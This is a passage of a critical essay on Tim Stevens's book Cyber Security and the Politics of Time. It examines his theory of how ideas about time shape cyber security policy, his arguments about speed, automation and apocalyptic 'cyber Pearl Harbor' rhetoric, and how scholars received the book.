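# Tim Stevens's Cyber Security and the Politics of Time

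## What the book is, how it argues and how scholars received it

Tim Stevens's *Cyber Security and the Politics of Time* is a work of political theory about the people who make cyber security policy and their ideas of past, present and future. Cambridge University Press published it in hardback in October 2015, with a copyright date of 2016, and in paperback in 2018. Stevens uses "cyber security" broadly, to cover both the protection of computers and networks and what governments do through networks for security, such as surveillance and operations against other states (pp. 8–11, 23).

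Stevens began as an archaeologist, with a first degree from University College London. According to *Dr Tim Stevens*, a profile by the London defence think tank RUSI, he completed a doctorate in War Studies at King's College London in 2013 on how elite understandings of time and history shape cyber security politics. The book grew out of that thesis. He returned to the department as a lecturer in 2016, and King's College London's *Professor Tim Stevens* lists his current post as Professor of International Security.

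"Security is an inherently temporal proposition", Stevens writes in his first sentence (p. 1). It always concerns the future, because people want security against harms that have not happened yet. He concedes that this point is "unremarkable and perhaps banal" (p. 2), but argues further that the assumptions about time that policymakers share help shape their politics. Those assumptions affect which threats seem urgent and which remedies seem reasonable. Policymakers rarely have to defend them because they rarely state them (p. 11).

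### The theory, worked through one example

Stevens's third chapter opens with official statements that can illustrate his whole theory (pp. 68–72). In its 2011 Cyber Security Strategy, the UK government compared the social effects of information technology to those of the railways and the discovery of metal smelting. Two years earlier it had written of "the wonders of an information revolution". In 2011 the White House also described the internet's effect on work and life as a revolution, and it had already called cyber security essential to realising the revolution's full potential. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, drew a comparison with the European discovery of the Western hemisphere. Officials in both countries were making much the same claim, that a new age has begun and that enjoying it depends on cyber security.

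To explain where such a story comes from, Stevens first defines cyber security as an assemblage, a term he takes from social theorists such as Bruno Latour and Manuel DeLanda. An assemblage is a changing collection of people, machines, rules and ideas that holds together only while someone keeps enlisting its parts. It has no will of its own. Servers, software, ministries, security firms, laws and smartphone owners all belong to this one, and most of them belong to other assemblages too (pp. 32–33). On this view, when a UK government strategy document promises citizens and businesses a share in a revolution, it is recruiting them into the assemblage as well as describing a policy.

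Stevens's cyber security communities are lasting groups within the assemblage, made up of officials, soldiers, firms, experts or journalists who share a view of what cyber threats are and what to do about them. He borrows from Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a scholar of cyber security politics at ETH Zürich, who separates coalitions that gather around one policy problem from constant groupings that try to establish a way of seeing the world. She also separates practical influence, such as setting an agenda, from influence over how a society understands reality. Stevens studies the constant groupings and their influence over that understanding (pp. 34–35).

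Each community has a security imaginary, the shared understandings and expectations that make certain security practices seem normal and legitimate (p. 36). The phrase comes from Joelien Pretorius, who adapted the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of a social imaginary. This imaginary shows in the strategies, whose writers assume without argument that a technological change of this size is a matter of national security.

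Part of any imaginary concerns time, and here Stevens draws on J.T. Fraser, who spent decades on a theory of time meant to serve both the sciences and the humanities. Fraser held that time itself developed as the universe grew more complex, and he distinguished six levels, each containing the ones below it (pp. 46–48). Light has no time, since for a photon nothing elapses between its creation and the present. Particles with mass have events that physicists can identify statistically but cannot put in sequence. Stars and galaxies have events in a countable order, but the order has no direction and the physical laws work equally well backwards. Living things have a past, a present and a future. The human mind adds awareness that time is passing. The highest level is sociotemporality, which is time as a society collectively knows it.

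Sociotemporality therefore includes what a society knows of the time of machines and of nature. Nobody experiences a processor's time, but people know about it through reasoning and instruments (p. 50) and argue from that knowledge. Stevens uses this point to connect the physics of computing to the politics of cyber security, and it matters for his later argument about acceleration. The underlying cosmology is less important to the book than the space he gives it would suggest. He grants that finding out whether physical time is real would not materially change social life, at least not immediately (p. 44). The rest of the book requires only that people form their sense of time partly from what they know of their machines, which a reader can accept without a view on the physics.

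Stevens uses the word "chronotype" for one particular bias or pattern in how a community thinks about time. John Bender and David Wellbery adapted the term from "chronotope", the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's word for the way a novel fuses time and space, and kept only the temporal half (pp. 57–60). The chronotype Stevens finds in the strategies is the belief that the present has broken with everything before it. Other patterns can exist beside it. In 2000 the UK government attributed the power of the communications revolution to its mixture of old and new, and in 2009 the White House attached to its Cyberspace Policy Review a long appendix on American regulation since the nineteenth century (pp. 70–72). Stevens regards such historical care as unusual.

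The last step is chronopolitics, the politics of time, which Stevens explains through the historian Charles Maier (pp. 64–66). Maier used the idea in two senses. The first is how rulers imagine time, because anyone who wants to govern offers a past to build on and a future to aim for. Soviet planners subordinated people's private present to a collective future, whereas the Nazis sought to perpetuate the present and restore an imagined past. The second is how governments influence the division of scarce time between work and leisure, and between private life and public duty.

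The information revolution fits the imagining of time very well. Once officials have cut the present off from the past, the situation looks exceptional and so seems to demand political action (p. 72). Connecting the revolution to allocation takes more inference. If it is already under way, the months a legislature spends deliberating may look wasted, but Stevens makes that case mainly through his argument about acceleration, not from the word "revolution".

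Stevens does not call the revolution an illusion, and he accepts that nobody could have waged cyber warfare before networked computers existed (p. 70). But he notes that British governments have registered a revolution since at least the mid-1950s (p. 68), which is a long time for a sudden change, and he thinks "evolution" is probably the more accurate word. The documents support his argument that people chose where to draw the line between ages and that the choice has political uses.

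### Its place in security studies

Most research on cyber security aims to improve it, as it did when Stevens wrote the book. Following the political theorist Robert Cox, Stevens calls such research problem-solving because it accepts the existing order and looks for ways to keep it safe. Critical research examines the assumptions that define the problem (pp. 24–25). Stevens considers his own work critical and sees no reason why a book about security must contribute to the state's security work.

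The best-developed critical approach available to Stevens was securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. Its central idea is that naming something a security threat is itself an act. A minister or general who does so claims the right to deal with the issue by extraordinary means. The theorists study how a group comes to understand something as a threat, and they set aside whether the danger objectively exists, which they think is unanswerable (pp. 25–26).

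Helen Nissenbaum used the theory to distinguish computer security from cyber security, two terms often used for the same thing. Computer security is the work engineers do to protect networks by technical means. People who speak of cyber security present the network as a staging ground for attacks on the nation, which helps justify exceptional measures. Lene Hansen and Nissenbaum later described cyber security as computer security plus securitisation (p. 26). Scholars can also use the theory to trace who gains from securitisation. After the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which many called the first cyberwar, the country gained a NATO cyber defence centre in Tallinn and NATO gained a cause to promote (p. 27).

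Stevens accepts much of this but objects that scholars in this tradition "tend to prioritise discourse over things" (p. 31). Cables, processors and code limit what anyone can do with a network, and an account of threat talk alone leaves out the conditions that allow such talk to arise. He therefore uses the concept of the assemblage, which includes both discourse and things. The objection is a good one, because talk could not have made citizens' telephones a route of attack if citizens had not been carrying networked telephones.

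Stevens gives hardware a place in his theory but does not find an equally direct way to study it. He writes in his conclusion that the main way to understand how people construct social reality is to analyse what the actors say (p. 206), so the book presents machines largely through other people's descriptions of them.

Stevens draws on Dunn Cavelty's history of US policy as well as her account of communities. Her 2008 book *Cyber-Security and Threat Politics* traced how US officials moved from worrying about technical information security and encryption in the 1980s to defending critical infrastructure as part of homeland security. Stevens also follows her warning that talk of a revolution makes everything involved look radically new.

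Stevens's thinking about time draws on scholars of International Relations (IR), the academic study of world politics. Kimberly Hutchings showed how far liberal and realist IR theories depend on a Western philosophy of history that runs through Kant, Hegel and Marx, and argued instead for "heterotemporality", the existence of many political times at once. Andrew Hom described how clock time and the territorial state developed together in Europe, and how colonisation and world war then made that clock time global. Ian Klinke applied Bakhtin's chronotope to geopolitics, and cautioned that critics of speed can themselves end up with a single, all-embracing picture of time (pp. 38–39). Stevens is therefore wary of any account in which one time, usually an accelerating one, governs everybody.

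### The evidence and what it can bear

Stevens works from public texts such as national strategies, military doctrine, company reports, trade journals, newspaper articles and think-tank papers. There are far too many to cover, so he concentrates on those that reflect the public debate or have the power to shape it, where, in Latour's phrase, "something happens" (p. 14). He consulted only English-language sources, most of them British or American.

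The state keeps much of the remaining record closed. British law long required many government papers to stay closed for thirty years, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts the intelligence services and information the government must protect for national security. Officials redact even some of the reports they must publish. Stevens therefore offers historical narratives and does not claim to write an authoritative history (pp. 14–15).

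Stevens's selection is enough to show that a way of thinking about time appears in prominent texts and recurs in two countries over many years, and what the writers wanted it to support. It cannot show how common that thinking is, because Stevens chose texts for their weight in the debate, and sweeping claims about human history help a text get attention. Departmental circulars and budget papers might contain far fewer claims of revolution.

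Published words also cannot settle what officials believe. Stevens cites Pentagon officials who admitted that apocalyptic language might be overstated but helped to put pressure on Congress (p. 198), so the imaginary is at least sometimes also a tactic. This need not trouble him much, since a story can have political effects whether or not the teller believes it. But it does matter for his claim that shared assumptions about time underlie the politics, because officials can use a slogan at a budget hearing without holding the assumption behind it.

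Causation is even harder to establish. Good evidence that the idea of an information revolution led a government to adopt a measure would be internal records of the decision, or a second government that faced similar threats with a different sense of time and chose differently. Most of those records are closed, and the book covers only two close allies, which rules out most such comparisons.

Stevens acknowledges much of this. In his closing pages he notes the absence of citizens, consumers and voters, as well as non-Western ideas of time, and recommends that others speak to people directly and use ethnographic methods (pp. 208–210). He describes the thesis that conceptions of time shape political behaviour as one "which I hope to have advanced, if not necessarily proven" (p. 210). He makes a much stronger claim in the introduction, that ideas about time are "fundamentally constitutive" of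 political behaviour (p. 11), but the evidence fits the more modest version better.

### Reception

No independent journal review of the book has been found. The available praise comes from the publisher's endorsements, which a bookseller reprints as a "Trade Review" on its page for the paperback, Stevens (2018), *Cyber Security and the Politics of Time*. Dunn Cavelty commends Stevens's command of "several, hitherto uncombined literatures" and calls the book a must-read for cyber security pundits. Mark Lacy of Lancaster University finds it "provocative and original". Publishers solicit and select such comments, and Dunn Cavelty is one of the scholars Stevens relies on most, so the endorsements give some indication of what specialists found new in the book but not of what they would have objected to.

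King's made larger claims for *Cyber Security and the Politics of Time* (2015) when it submitted the book to the Research Excellence Framework of 2021, the national exercise that grades British university research. It asked the assessors to give the book double weight, arguing in part that it was "the only book-length critical treatment of cybersecurity as political practice in a decade". Dunn Cavelty's book, which Stevens treats as a leading work of critical analysis, had appeared seven years before his. It counts against the claim if King's meant the decade before Stevens's book, but falls outside the period if King's meant the ten years before the assessment.

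The university's other reason was that Stevens had written "the first book since 2008 to explore time and temporality in International Relations", which is wrong as worded. The 2008 book is evidently Hutchings's *Time and World Politics*. *Review Feature* (Calkivik 2021), a survey of recent writing on the subject, lists several later books that deal explicitly with time in world politics, including Tom Lundborg's *Politics of the Event* (2012). Stevens himself discusses Lundborg's work on the September 11 attacks (pp. 40–41). He also repeats a warning from the sociologist Helga Nowotny that scholars like to announce the neglect of time as a "protective assertion" before reading what others have written about it (p. 38).

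The claim still has some merit. The introduction to a volume on time and global politics from E-IR, an open-access publisher, describes a discipline that had long studied space but had only recently become interested in time. Stevens was therefore early, though not first. His own claim about his contribution is narrower and easier to defend. He writes that research on how security professionals imagine and rehearse the future had not yet substantively addressed cyber security, and that he extends it to that field (p. 41).

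Cambridge University Press's *Crossref Citations* lists twenty works from 2016 to 2022 that cite the book. Their titles suggest that about a dozen concern cyber security or cyber conflict and five concern time in politics. One of the twenty, by Bassant Hassib and James Shires, is about cyber security politics in Egypt, which is not one of the two countries Stevens examined.

Scholars of time have mostly cited Stevens to show that their field exists. A chapter on war published by E-IR lists him with Hutchings, Hom and others who treated time as a topic in its own right and not a matter of history or method. Writers on cyber security have sometimes engaged with his work even less. In a review of *The Hacked World Order*, Adam Segal's book on states and hacking, Strand (2016) says experienced readers will recognise most of Segal's arguments and examples from earlier literature, and names Stevens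 beside Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war and Richard Clarke's warning about it. Clarke promises in his subtitle to tell readers about the next threat to national security "and what to do about it", which is the problem-solving approach that Stevens wanted to get away from. Neither the chapter nor the review uses or disputes Stevens's theory.

Stevens drew on Hom's earlier work on clock time, and Hom (2018) cites Stevens in *Timing is Everything*, an article in *International Studies Quarterly*. Calkivik reports that Hom, in a 2020 book, criticises talk of acceleration as deterministic and based on a narrow idea of how time and technology relate. Stevens had made a very similar criticism five years earlier, but this does not prove that he influenced Hom, since both had read Hutchings and could have reached the point separately.

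## Speed: whether cyber security policy must keep up with its machines

Stevens argues against talk of acceleration in the third chapter and again near the end. He thinks two groups have accepted the mistaken premise that the speed of computers sets the pace for everyone. Officials and practitioners believe that attacks now happen at the speed of networks and that government has fallen behind, so defenders should automate and policymakers should hurry. Theorists of speed reply that this hurry wears down democracy.

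### The case for hurrying

The official case for speed begins with how fast an attack can arrive. In 2009 William Lynn, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said attacks come "in milliseconds at network speed", and the White House wrote that they cross borders at light speed (p. 78). The physics is roughly right, since light in an optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A person, by comparison, needs about a tenth of a second to respond to any stimulus (p. 80). Computer scientists add that people exchange information too slowly to adapt to new threats, and that differences of language, law and organisation slow them further in a crisis (p. 79).

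Automation is the obvious answer. In one design that Stevens cites, software agents called "sergeants" and "sentinels" do most of the work, within limits that human supervisors set. "Active defence" systems detect an attack, block it and look for its source without waiting for an operator. By the mid-1990s, proponents were comparing them to the human immune system. In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed Plan X, partly so that commanders could launch attacks and counterattacks from prepared scenarios instead of typing in code, which took too long. Two years later Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked American secrets, disclosed a few details of a National Security Agency programme called MonsterMind. It would neutralise foreign attacks instantly and autonomously, and could also launch retaliatory strikes (p. 79).

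Speed is a much stronger reason to automate blocking than to automate counterstrikes. Malicious traffic does its damage unless something stops it at once, and no person can react that fast. But once software has blocked an attack, a few milliseconds matter far less, and a counterstrike may hit a bystander whose computer the attacker has taken over.

Officials also treat speed as a competition between nations. When Stevens wrote, the fastest computer in the world was China's Tianhe-2, which performed nearly 34 quadrillion operations a second. President Obama spoke of a new "Sputnik moment", members of Congress from both parties proposed a Super Computing Leadership Act, and US intelligence agencies paid for research into machines about forty times faster (pp. 81–83). Obama's science advisers had dismissed talk of an arms race as a distraction. In Britain, David Cameron told business executives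 that "in this global race you are quick or you're dead" (p. 83). The race, like the information revolution, has long been described as being at a decisive moment. Stevens notes that an earlier Conservative government ran a campaign in 1982 with the slogan "Without IT, Britain will decline – very fast".

The sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that after the French Revolution the left wanted to speed history up and the right wanted to slow it down, and that the two have since almost changed places. Stevens finds no such disagreement over cyber security, because both sides want more of it immediately (p. 84). The need for haste has therefore received little political scrutiny.

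### The feeling of falling behind

Stevens then discusses what he calls deceleration, a word officials almost never use. He means relative slowing. A legislature that works at its usual pace will feel slower if the technology around it is speeding up (pp. 85–86).

He describes this feeling with three terms from economics (p. 86). Recognition lag is the time between a problem arising and an authority noticing it. Policy lag is the time the authority then takes to respond. Effectiveness lag is the time before the response has a measurable result. As an example of recognition lag, he cites the security company Mandiant, which reported in 2014 that victims took an average of 229 days to detect an attack on their networks, down from 243 in 2012.

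The security expert Bruce Schneier describes a "security gap", the time between criminals learning to exploit a new technology and defenders restoring the balance. He thinks the gap widens when technology changes quickly (p. 87). A witness told a House of Commons committee that the threat was probably evolving too fast for policy to catch up. The think tank Chatham House imagined a government analyst who sets out to observe the flintlock musket in battle and arrives to find that someone has invented the Maxim gun (pp. 89–90).

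These statements contain two complaints. One is that existing rules are out of date, which a government can fix by passing new ones. The other is that new rules will be out of date when they arrive. If the second is right, ordinary legislation can never be fast enough, and the complaint becomes an argument for avoiding it. Stevens quotes one insider who disagrees and thinks the pace is rapid but not "blinding or impossible to describe and manage", because governments bring technologies under control as they gain experience of them. Stevens agrees that the history supports this, but says it has not changed how people perceive the pace (p. 90).

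Stevens's main example of a government bypassing the legislature is Obama's use of executive orders in 2013, after Congress failed to pass the Cyber Security Act of 2012. Critics accused the president of circumventing the legislative process, but Stevens points out that executive orders are a standard tool and that presidents tend not to issue ones that Congress is likely to overturn (pp. 91–92).

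The episode is weak evidence that networks have become too fast for democracy to keep up with. Stevens describes a deeply divided Congress, and the votes would still have been missing if the internet had been slower. The episode does show how a feeling of lag can affect politics, because people who describe a disagreement as a delay can present bypassing the legislature as catching up.

### The theorists of speed

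Paul Virilio, a French urbanist and social theorist, gives the most pessimistic account. He argues that once communication reaches the speed of light, nobody needs to travel, and the result is inertia. Politics then falls under a "tyranny of real time", in which reflexes replace decisions. In his view, democracy cannot survive this because it requires people to reflect before they act (pp. 88, 91).

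William Scheuerman, a political theorist, makes a more institutional argument. Legislatures deliberate slowly, and the rule of law depends on stability and continuity with the past. Both fit badly with a society that prizes speed, so antidemocratic institutions benefit (p. 92). Researchers could test this, for instance by checking whether executives gain power over legislatures in the policy areas that change fastest, but it is hard to think of a comparable test for Virilio's argument.

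Robert Hassan, who writes on time and digital networks, adds that no rate of communication or productivity ever counts as fast enough (pp. 90–91). If he is right, policymakers cannot "keep up" even in principle. Hassan also complains of the "abbreviated thinking" behind policies that governments adopt under pressure to speed up (p. 88).

Stevens takes these warnings seriously, sometimes more than his own theory justifies. He says many would regard Virilio's vision as "dystopian hyperbole" (p. 91), but two pages later he writes that the experience of relative speed "inevitably jeopardises" democratic politics. Near the end of the book he is calmer and says cyber security politics still has room for ethical judgement (p. 187). This later position fits better with his view that no single time governs everybody.

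### The logic of real time

Stevens thinks that four tendencies, which he calls chronopolitical logics, organise the politics of cyber security. One of them, "real time", is to treat the world as a single present, running at the speed of information technology, in which everyone must act now (pp. 186–190). He thinks people act on this view, although he does not think it is accurate. He sees signs of this in automated defence, in the possible shift of decisions from legislatures to executives, and in the general sense that existing institutions are inadequate.

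The idea has a plausible history. E.P. Thompson described how industrial capitalism replaced the natural rhythms of work with the discipline of the clock. In 1884 an international conference fixed the prime meridian at Greenwich, and about a century later engineers adopted a standard protocol for synchronising computers' clocks (p. 188). These events can be read as steady progress towards one machine time for the whole planet.

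Stevens objects that this reading is technological determinism. It assumes that technology develops along one line and that social results follow, which leaves out the people who decide what to build and automate (pp. 187–188). He also thinks it is factually wrong, because even the internet, which seems to impose one global time, combines many times that arise from the relations between its technical parts and its users (p. 189). For example, a bank and a parliament with synchronised clocks can still make decisions at different rates.

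Stevens then notes that officials describe a world too fast for politics, yet keep making policy for it. To explain this, he draws on Hassan, who disagrees with Virilio and argues that complete real time cannot arrive because "imperfect humans constantly get in the way of perfect systems" (p. 190). Stevens goes further and says that politics depends on the lag officials complain about, because people need the time between an event and the response to disagree and choose.

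This is the most original step in the argument, but it is less reassuring than it seems. People do get in the way of systems, but Plan X and MonsterMind were attempts to remove the people. Stevens could answer that removing them is also a political choice that others could reverse. That is true as long as the public knows about the choice, and the public learned of MonsterMind from a leak.

### Three timescales and a major attack

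In a short article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Stevens turns this into practical advice. Computers work in fractions of a second that people cannot comprehend, so people delegate split-second responses to them. Specialists also make rapid decisions, but their job is to shape the rules the machines follow and let the machines make the millisecond decisions. Policymakers take much longer because they work through institutions that deliberate and negotiate.

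Stevens's example is a major attack that damages infrastructure and harms people. He would leave rapid reaction to responders, so that policymakers can make policy for the future and do not overreact to the past. Suppose the attack cuts off a city's electricity. Software could immediately isolate the infected control systems, following rules that engineers wrote beforehand. Engineers would then spend hours or days restoring the supply and finding out how the attackers got in. Legislators could wait for those findings, rather than guess at the cause in the first week, and then take months to decide whether power companies should meet a new security standard.

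The scheme works less well for urgent decisions that belong to politicians. A government may have only hours to decide whether to declare an emergency, name the attacker or retaliate. The answer most consistent with Stevens's argument is to settle as much as possible slowly, in advance, especially the rules for automated retaliation. A rule that allows software to strike back at another country is a decision about the use of force, even though a specialist writes it. Elected politicians should therefore approve it before anyone puts it into code, but the article's division of labour does not provide for this.

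### Whether slower policy is better

Stevens writes in the CREST article that there is no evidence that hasty policy is better than policy made slowly, and adds that "the opposite is true", because the developments are so significant that people should think about them longer. That is a reason for care, but it does not show that careful policies have turned out better.

He had been more cautious in *Cyber Security and the Politics of Time*, where he wrote that the opposite is "probably" true. He argued there that policymakers in a hurry tend to put political expediency ahead of accuracy, ethics and long-term effects, citing the reactions of the United States and its allies to the attacks of September 11, 2001 (p. 88). This is a single case, from counter-terrorism, and critics discuss it because they think it went badly. A proper test would compare the results of fast and slow cyber security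 policies, including slow ones that came too late. Neither Stevens nor the officials he quotes have such a comparison, though the officials need one more if they want to bypass normal procedure.

Stevens's own account of lag shows where delay does harm. During the 229 days that Mandiant reported, attackers had free access to their victims' data, and nobody was deliberating because nobody knew about the intrusion. The figure is awkward for officials too, because a victim who takes more than seven months to notice an intruder would gain far more from noticing sooner than from reacting milliseconds faster. Recognition lag is therefore almost entirely harmful, and so is effectiveness lag. Stevens's defence of "some distance between action and reaction" can apply only to policy lag, and then only if people spend the time thinking. He agrees that governments should reduce "bureaucratic torpor",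 but he gives no way of telling it from deliberation.

Stevens says that the duration of each lag is less important than the perception of it (p. 87). That is reasonable in a study of how people experience time, but it limits the book's use for judging whether policymakers are actually too slow. That judgment requires knowing how long they take and what happens meanwhile.

In a later post for the blog *Transforming Society*, Stevens (2023) explains that few firms want to pay for security, that most jurisdictions regulate manufacturers weakly, and that insecure products therefore sell cheaply and in large numbers. If so, more insecure devices enter homes and offices with every year that passes without regulation, and many will remain there after the law changes. Delay also benefits the companies that sell them. Stevens's concept of chronopolitics includes the question of who controls other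 people's time, so it would have been natural for him to ask who gains when a legislature takes longer.

In *Slowing Down Modernity*, Vostal warns against treating slowness as an unquestioned good. He argues that it is also a commodity, that it can serve a politics of parochialism and fear, and that people do not always want it. Most of this criticism does not apply to Stevens, because he recommends slowness only for policymaking and is content for machines and responders to be fast. But people waiting for protection may still not want policymaking to be slow.

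In *Is faster better?* (2020), Jack Amoureux looks beyond cyber security to American drone strikes, reactions to the 2012 attack in Benghazi and fears of global disease. He argues that ideas about pace and space work together to make certain policies look legitimate. The White House's remark about light speed fits this argument well because it makes every enemy seem close as well as quick, which helps to justify action far from home. Amoureux's examples also suggest that calls for speed do not depend on computer networks, so the physics of fibre optics cannot fully explain them.

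The example of disease also shows that haste is sometimes right. Infections multiply, so an early measure can prevent many more cases than the same measure a month later. Malware that reaches hundreds of thousands of computers within hours (p. 78) spreads in a similar way. But the threat that a surveillance law addresses may not grow much during an extra month of debate, and a badly written law can last for years. Whether faster is better depends largely on how quickly the harm grows while people deliberate, which neither Stevens nor the officials he criticises estimate.

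A little direct evidence exists about the specialists in the middle. In *Slow Education and Cognitive Agility* (2019), Knox and colleagues used "slow" teaching techniques with 37 cadets during a three-year degree at the Norwegian Defence Cyber Academy, then collected data on them in a two-week cyber defence exercise. They studied cognitive agility, which an earlier version of the work, *Education for Cognitive Agility*, defines as the ability to understand, monitor and regulate one's own flexible use of thinking strategies. The researchers measure it as movement around a "Hybrid Space" with two dimensions, cyber to physical and strategic to tactical. For example, a cadet moves in this space when their attention turns from a line of malicious code to its consequences for a military operation.

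The study linked reflective pondering, self-regulation and awareness of one's own thinking with greater agility. This fits Stevens's view that operators need time to think about the systems they supervise, and it suggests that slow preparation may suit people who later have to act quickly. But the association comes from one small group and cannot show that the teaching caused the agility or that ordinary teaching would have done worse, and it has no bearing on how long a parliament should take to decide policy.

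### What the policy is for

Stevens finally argues in the CREST article that the hurry distracts people from the more important question of what cyber security is for. He writes that societies need to decide this, and that at present they give too much weight to security agencies and big business and too little to citizens' needs and rights. He made the question the title of a later book for general readers, *What Is Cybersecurity For?* (2023). In it he presents cyber security as a political project with competing visions of its purpose, and he includes a chapter on human security, the safety of people as distinct from that of states. In a podcast about the book, Stevens (2023) discussed whether individual users' interests can ever come first, given the power of the largest technology companies.

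In the *Transforming Society* post, Stevens says that cyber security is not working well enough, and gives three reasons. Nobody can prove that software or hardware is completely secure. Firms have little incentive to make them more secure. States that can use cyber capabilities offensively tend to do so, including those that lead efforts to promote responsible behaviour, and this hinders agreement on global rules. He does not list slow government, although it is partly responsible for weak regulation. Automated retaliation would probably make the third problem worse. Stevens does partly agree with the officials, since he writes that cyberspace is a dynamic environment and that policy needs to be dynamic too.

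Whether a policy is behind also depends on what people want from it. A security agency that wants access to private messages and a citizen who wants to keep them private may both complain that the law has failed to keep up with encryption, but they want opposite laws.

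## Disaster: how forecasts, historical comparisons and exercises shape policy

The best reason to hurry would be that a disaster is close. Specialists have warned of one since at least 1991. The middle chapters of *Cyber Security and the Politics of Time* examine how specialists imagine such a disaster, which past events they compare it to and how governments rehearse for it.

### The case for sounding the alarm

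Electricity, banking and transport depend on computer networks that nobody can make completely secure, as Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a conference in 1967 (p. 115). The electricity grid powers the computers that help control it, so a fault in one can disable the other and then everything that relies on either (p. 118). Such a cascading failure may be out of control before anyone understands it.

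Those who warn of cyber disaster add that prevention needs money and laws, which politicians won't provide until the public takes notice. In January 1991 Winn Schwartau, an information security specialist, wrote in *Computerworld* magazine that an assault on computer systems could be "an electronic Pearl Harbor". That June he told a congressional subcommittee that government and commercial systems were essentially defenceless (pp. 130–131). Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, made the Pearl Harbor comparison most prominently in 2012, when he described simultaneous cyber attacks on infrastructure, combined with a physical attack, that would kill people and "paralyze and shock the nation" (p. 132).

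Arthur Cebrowski, a leading American theorist of networked warfare, had explained in 1998 why the comparison with Pearl Harbor was useful. The attack turned a distant, abstract threat into an immediate one, and its real effects were on policy, law and national commitment (p. 135). A good warning would produce those effects without the deaths. Many policymakers who use this language think that attacks are certain but that governments can prevent a catastrophe if they act in time (p. 137). Warnings are sometimes correct. Richard Clarke, a former White House official, warned of an attack like that of September 11, 2001, and was ignored (p. 106).

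This is a reasonable case for preparing, but it does not include an estimate of how likely the disaster is. Without one, nobody can tell how much preparation is enough, or whether the money would do more good against ordinary crime.

### Signs of the end

Clarke's 2010 book with Robert Knake, *Cyber War*, contains a five-page account of what Stevens and others call "cyber doom". In it, aircraft fall from the sky, trains derail, pipelines explode, satellites spin out of orbit and the government finally loses control (p. 103). Howard Schmidt, who became President Obama's cyber security adviser, had already written in a memoir that such an event was possible ("Sure") but not likely ("Absolutely not") (p. 104).

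Stevens is more interested in how these stories treat time. The people who tell them read a list of real incidents as signs of what is coming (p. 106). One is the 2007 attacks on Estonia. Another is Stuxnet, a computer worm, presumably American and Israeli, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment facilities and was discovered in 2010. The incidents had different causes and effects, but when listed together they seem to lead toward disaster, and each new one makes that disaster look closer.

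The predicted disaster has no date, so the forecast cannot be proved wrong. In 2014 Eugene Kaspersky, who runs a security company, said of a global cyberterrorist attack, "I don't know when or where", but he feared it would happen. Stevens remarks that Kaspersky may be right and is very unlikely to be wrong in the end (p. 107).

Stevens calls this thinking apocalyptic, partly because an apocalypse, in the word's original sense, reveals something and opens the way to a new order. The journalist Scott Berinato argued in 2003 that after a true digital Pearl Harbor, the public would learn that the losses had been avoidable, and lawsuits and regulation would then improve security (p. 134). Others say that governments will not do enough until a cataclysm happens. Stevens concludes that people who give such warnings in some sense desire the disaster (p. 119). That goes too far, because someone can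 expect a disaster to prompt reform without wanting it to happen.

The warners also believe that disaster is inherent in the technology. Stevens connects this belief with the theory of normal accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A train crash can have a single cause, such as locked brakes, but in a highly complex system several small faults, each harmless alone, can combine in ways that no designer foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, each step sets off the next before operators can intervene. Perrow calls such accidents normal because they are unavoidable in these systems, even if they are rare. Safety devices can make matters worse because they add more parts that can interact (p. 111).

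The "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how hard it can be to tell an accident from an attack. American share prices plunged and recovered within hours. Some people suspected a cyber attack, but later explanations pointed to feedback between automated trading programs (p. 112).

Perrow's theory supports warnings of cyber catastrophe less than it may seem to. It implies that failures will happen and that a few will be severe, but not that one will bring down a society. It also suggests a remedy, which is to build simpler systems with more slack between their parts.

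Governments have mostly turned to a different remedy, resilience, which is the ability to withstand a major disruption without unacceptable damage and to recover at an acceptable cost and speed (p. 114). Resilience is useful in cyber security because it doesn't depend on knowing who was responsible, which investigators often struggle to establish. A hospital that can work on paper for a week can do so whether a foreign army or a software bug caused the disruption. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls resilience the best answer available and thinks society can survive more than people assume.

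Stevens worries that resilience can encourage fatalism, because people who see the system as the cause of disasters may stop asking how to change it (pp. 114, 121). The worry is fair where someone could have acted differently. A company that sells insecure software, for example, benefits when officials treat its failures as unavoidable. But a government can demand both backup plans from hospitals and better products from suppliers, and Stevens allows that resilience may also have a more positive side.

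### Borrowing a catastrophe

Cyber security has no founding event like the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki (p. 145), which nuclear strategists could cite when they described what they feared. Stevens argues that advocates of cyber security borrow such an event from elsewhere. Some have also tried to give a cyber attack that status. The speaker of Estonia's parliament likened the 2007 attacks to a nuclear explosion, and a journalist called Stuxnet "the Hiroshima of cyber-war" (pp. 145–146). But the Estonian attacks destroyed no city, and the machines Stuxnet damaged were unfamiliar to most people.

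Comparing a cyber attack to Pearl Harbor evokes deaths, surprise and a national awakening. It also makes the attack seem to call for a military response. Private companies own most of the networks, so an intrusion could count as a business loss or a crime, but the comparison presents it as an attack on the nation (p. 140).

Critics have often pointed out that the comparison is poor. The strategist John Arquilla preferred the German campaign against Atlantic shipping in 1942, which wore its victims down over time (p. 133). Stevens replies, with good evidence, that accuracy was never the main attraction. In 1998 a Washington think tank proposed "electronic Waterloo" as a closer match for a long, planned campaign against the United States, but hardly anyone adopted it, presumably because Waterloo means little to Americans. A 1999 Australian article used "electronic Gallipoli" in its title and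 never mentioned Gallipoli again (pp. 143–144). The choice of comparison would depend less on the audience's nationality if advocates were choosing for accuracy.

The comparisons have also become less specific. Janet Napolitano, the US homeland security secretary, warned of a "cyber 9/11" and invoked Hurricane Sandy while the country was still dealing with the storm (pp. 141–142). A hurricane has no motive, so by this stage officials were comparing only the scale of the damage, which is little help in deciding whom to deter or what to repair.

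It is harder to show that the comparisons changed policy. American spending and attempts at legislation increased while officials were using them, but Stevens admits that he cannot trace a definite causal link (p. 136). Attacks were also increasing, which would have been a reason to spend more even without the comparisons.

### Rehearsing the future

Exercises go further than speeches, because participants have to act as if the disaster were happening. Stevens says they "inhabit the future", a phrase he borrows from Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster, who study how governments prepare for catastrophe (pp. 151–153).

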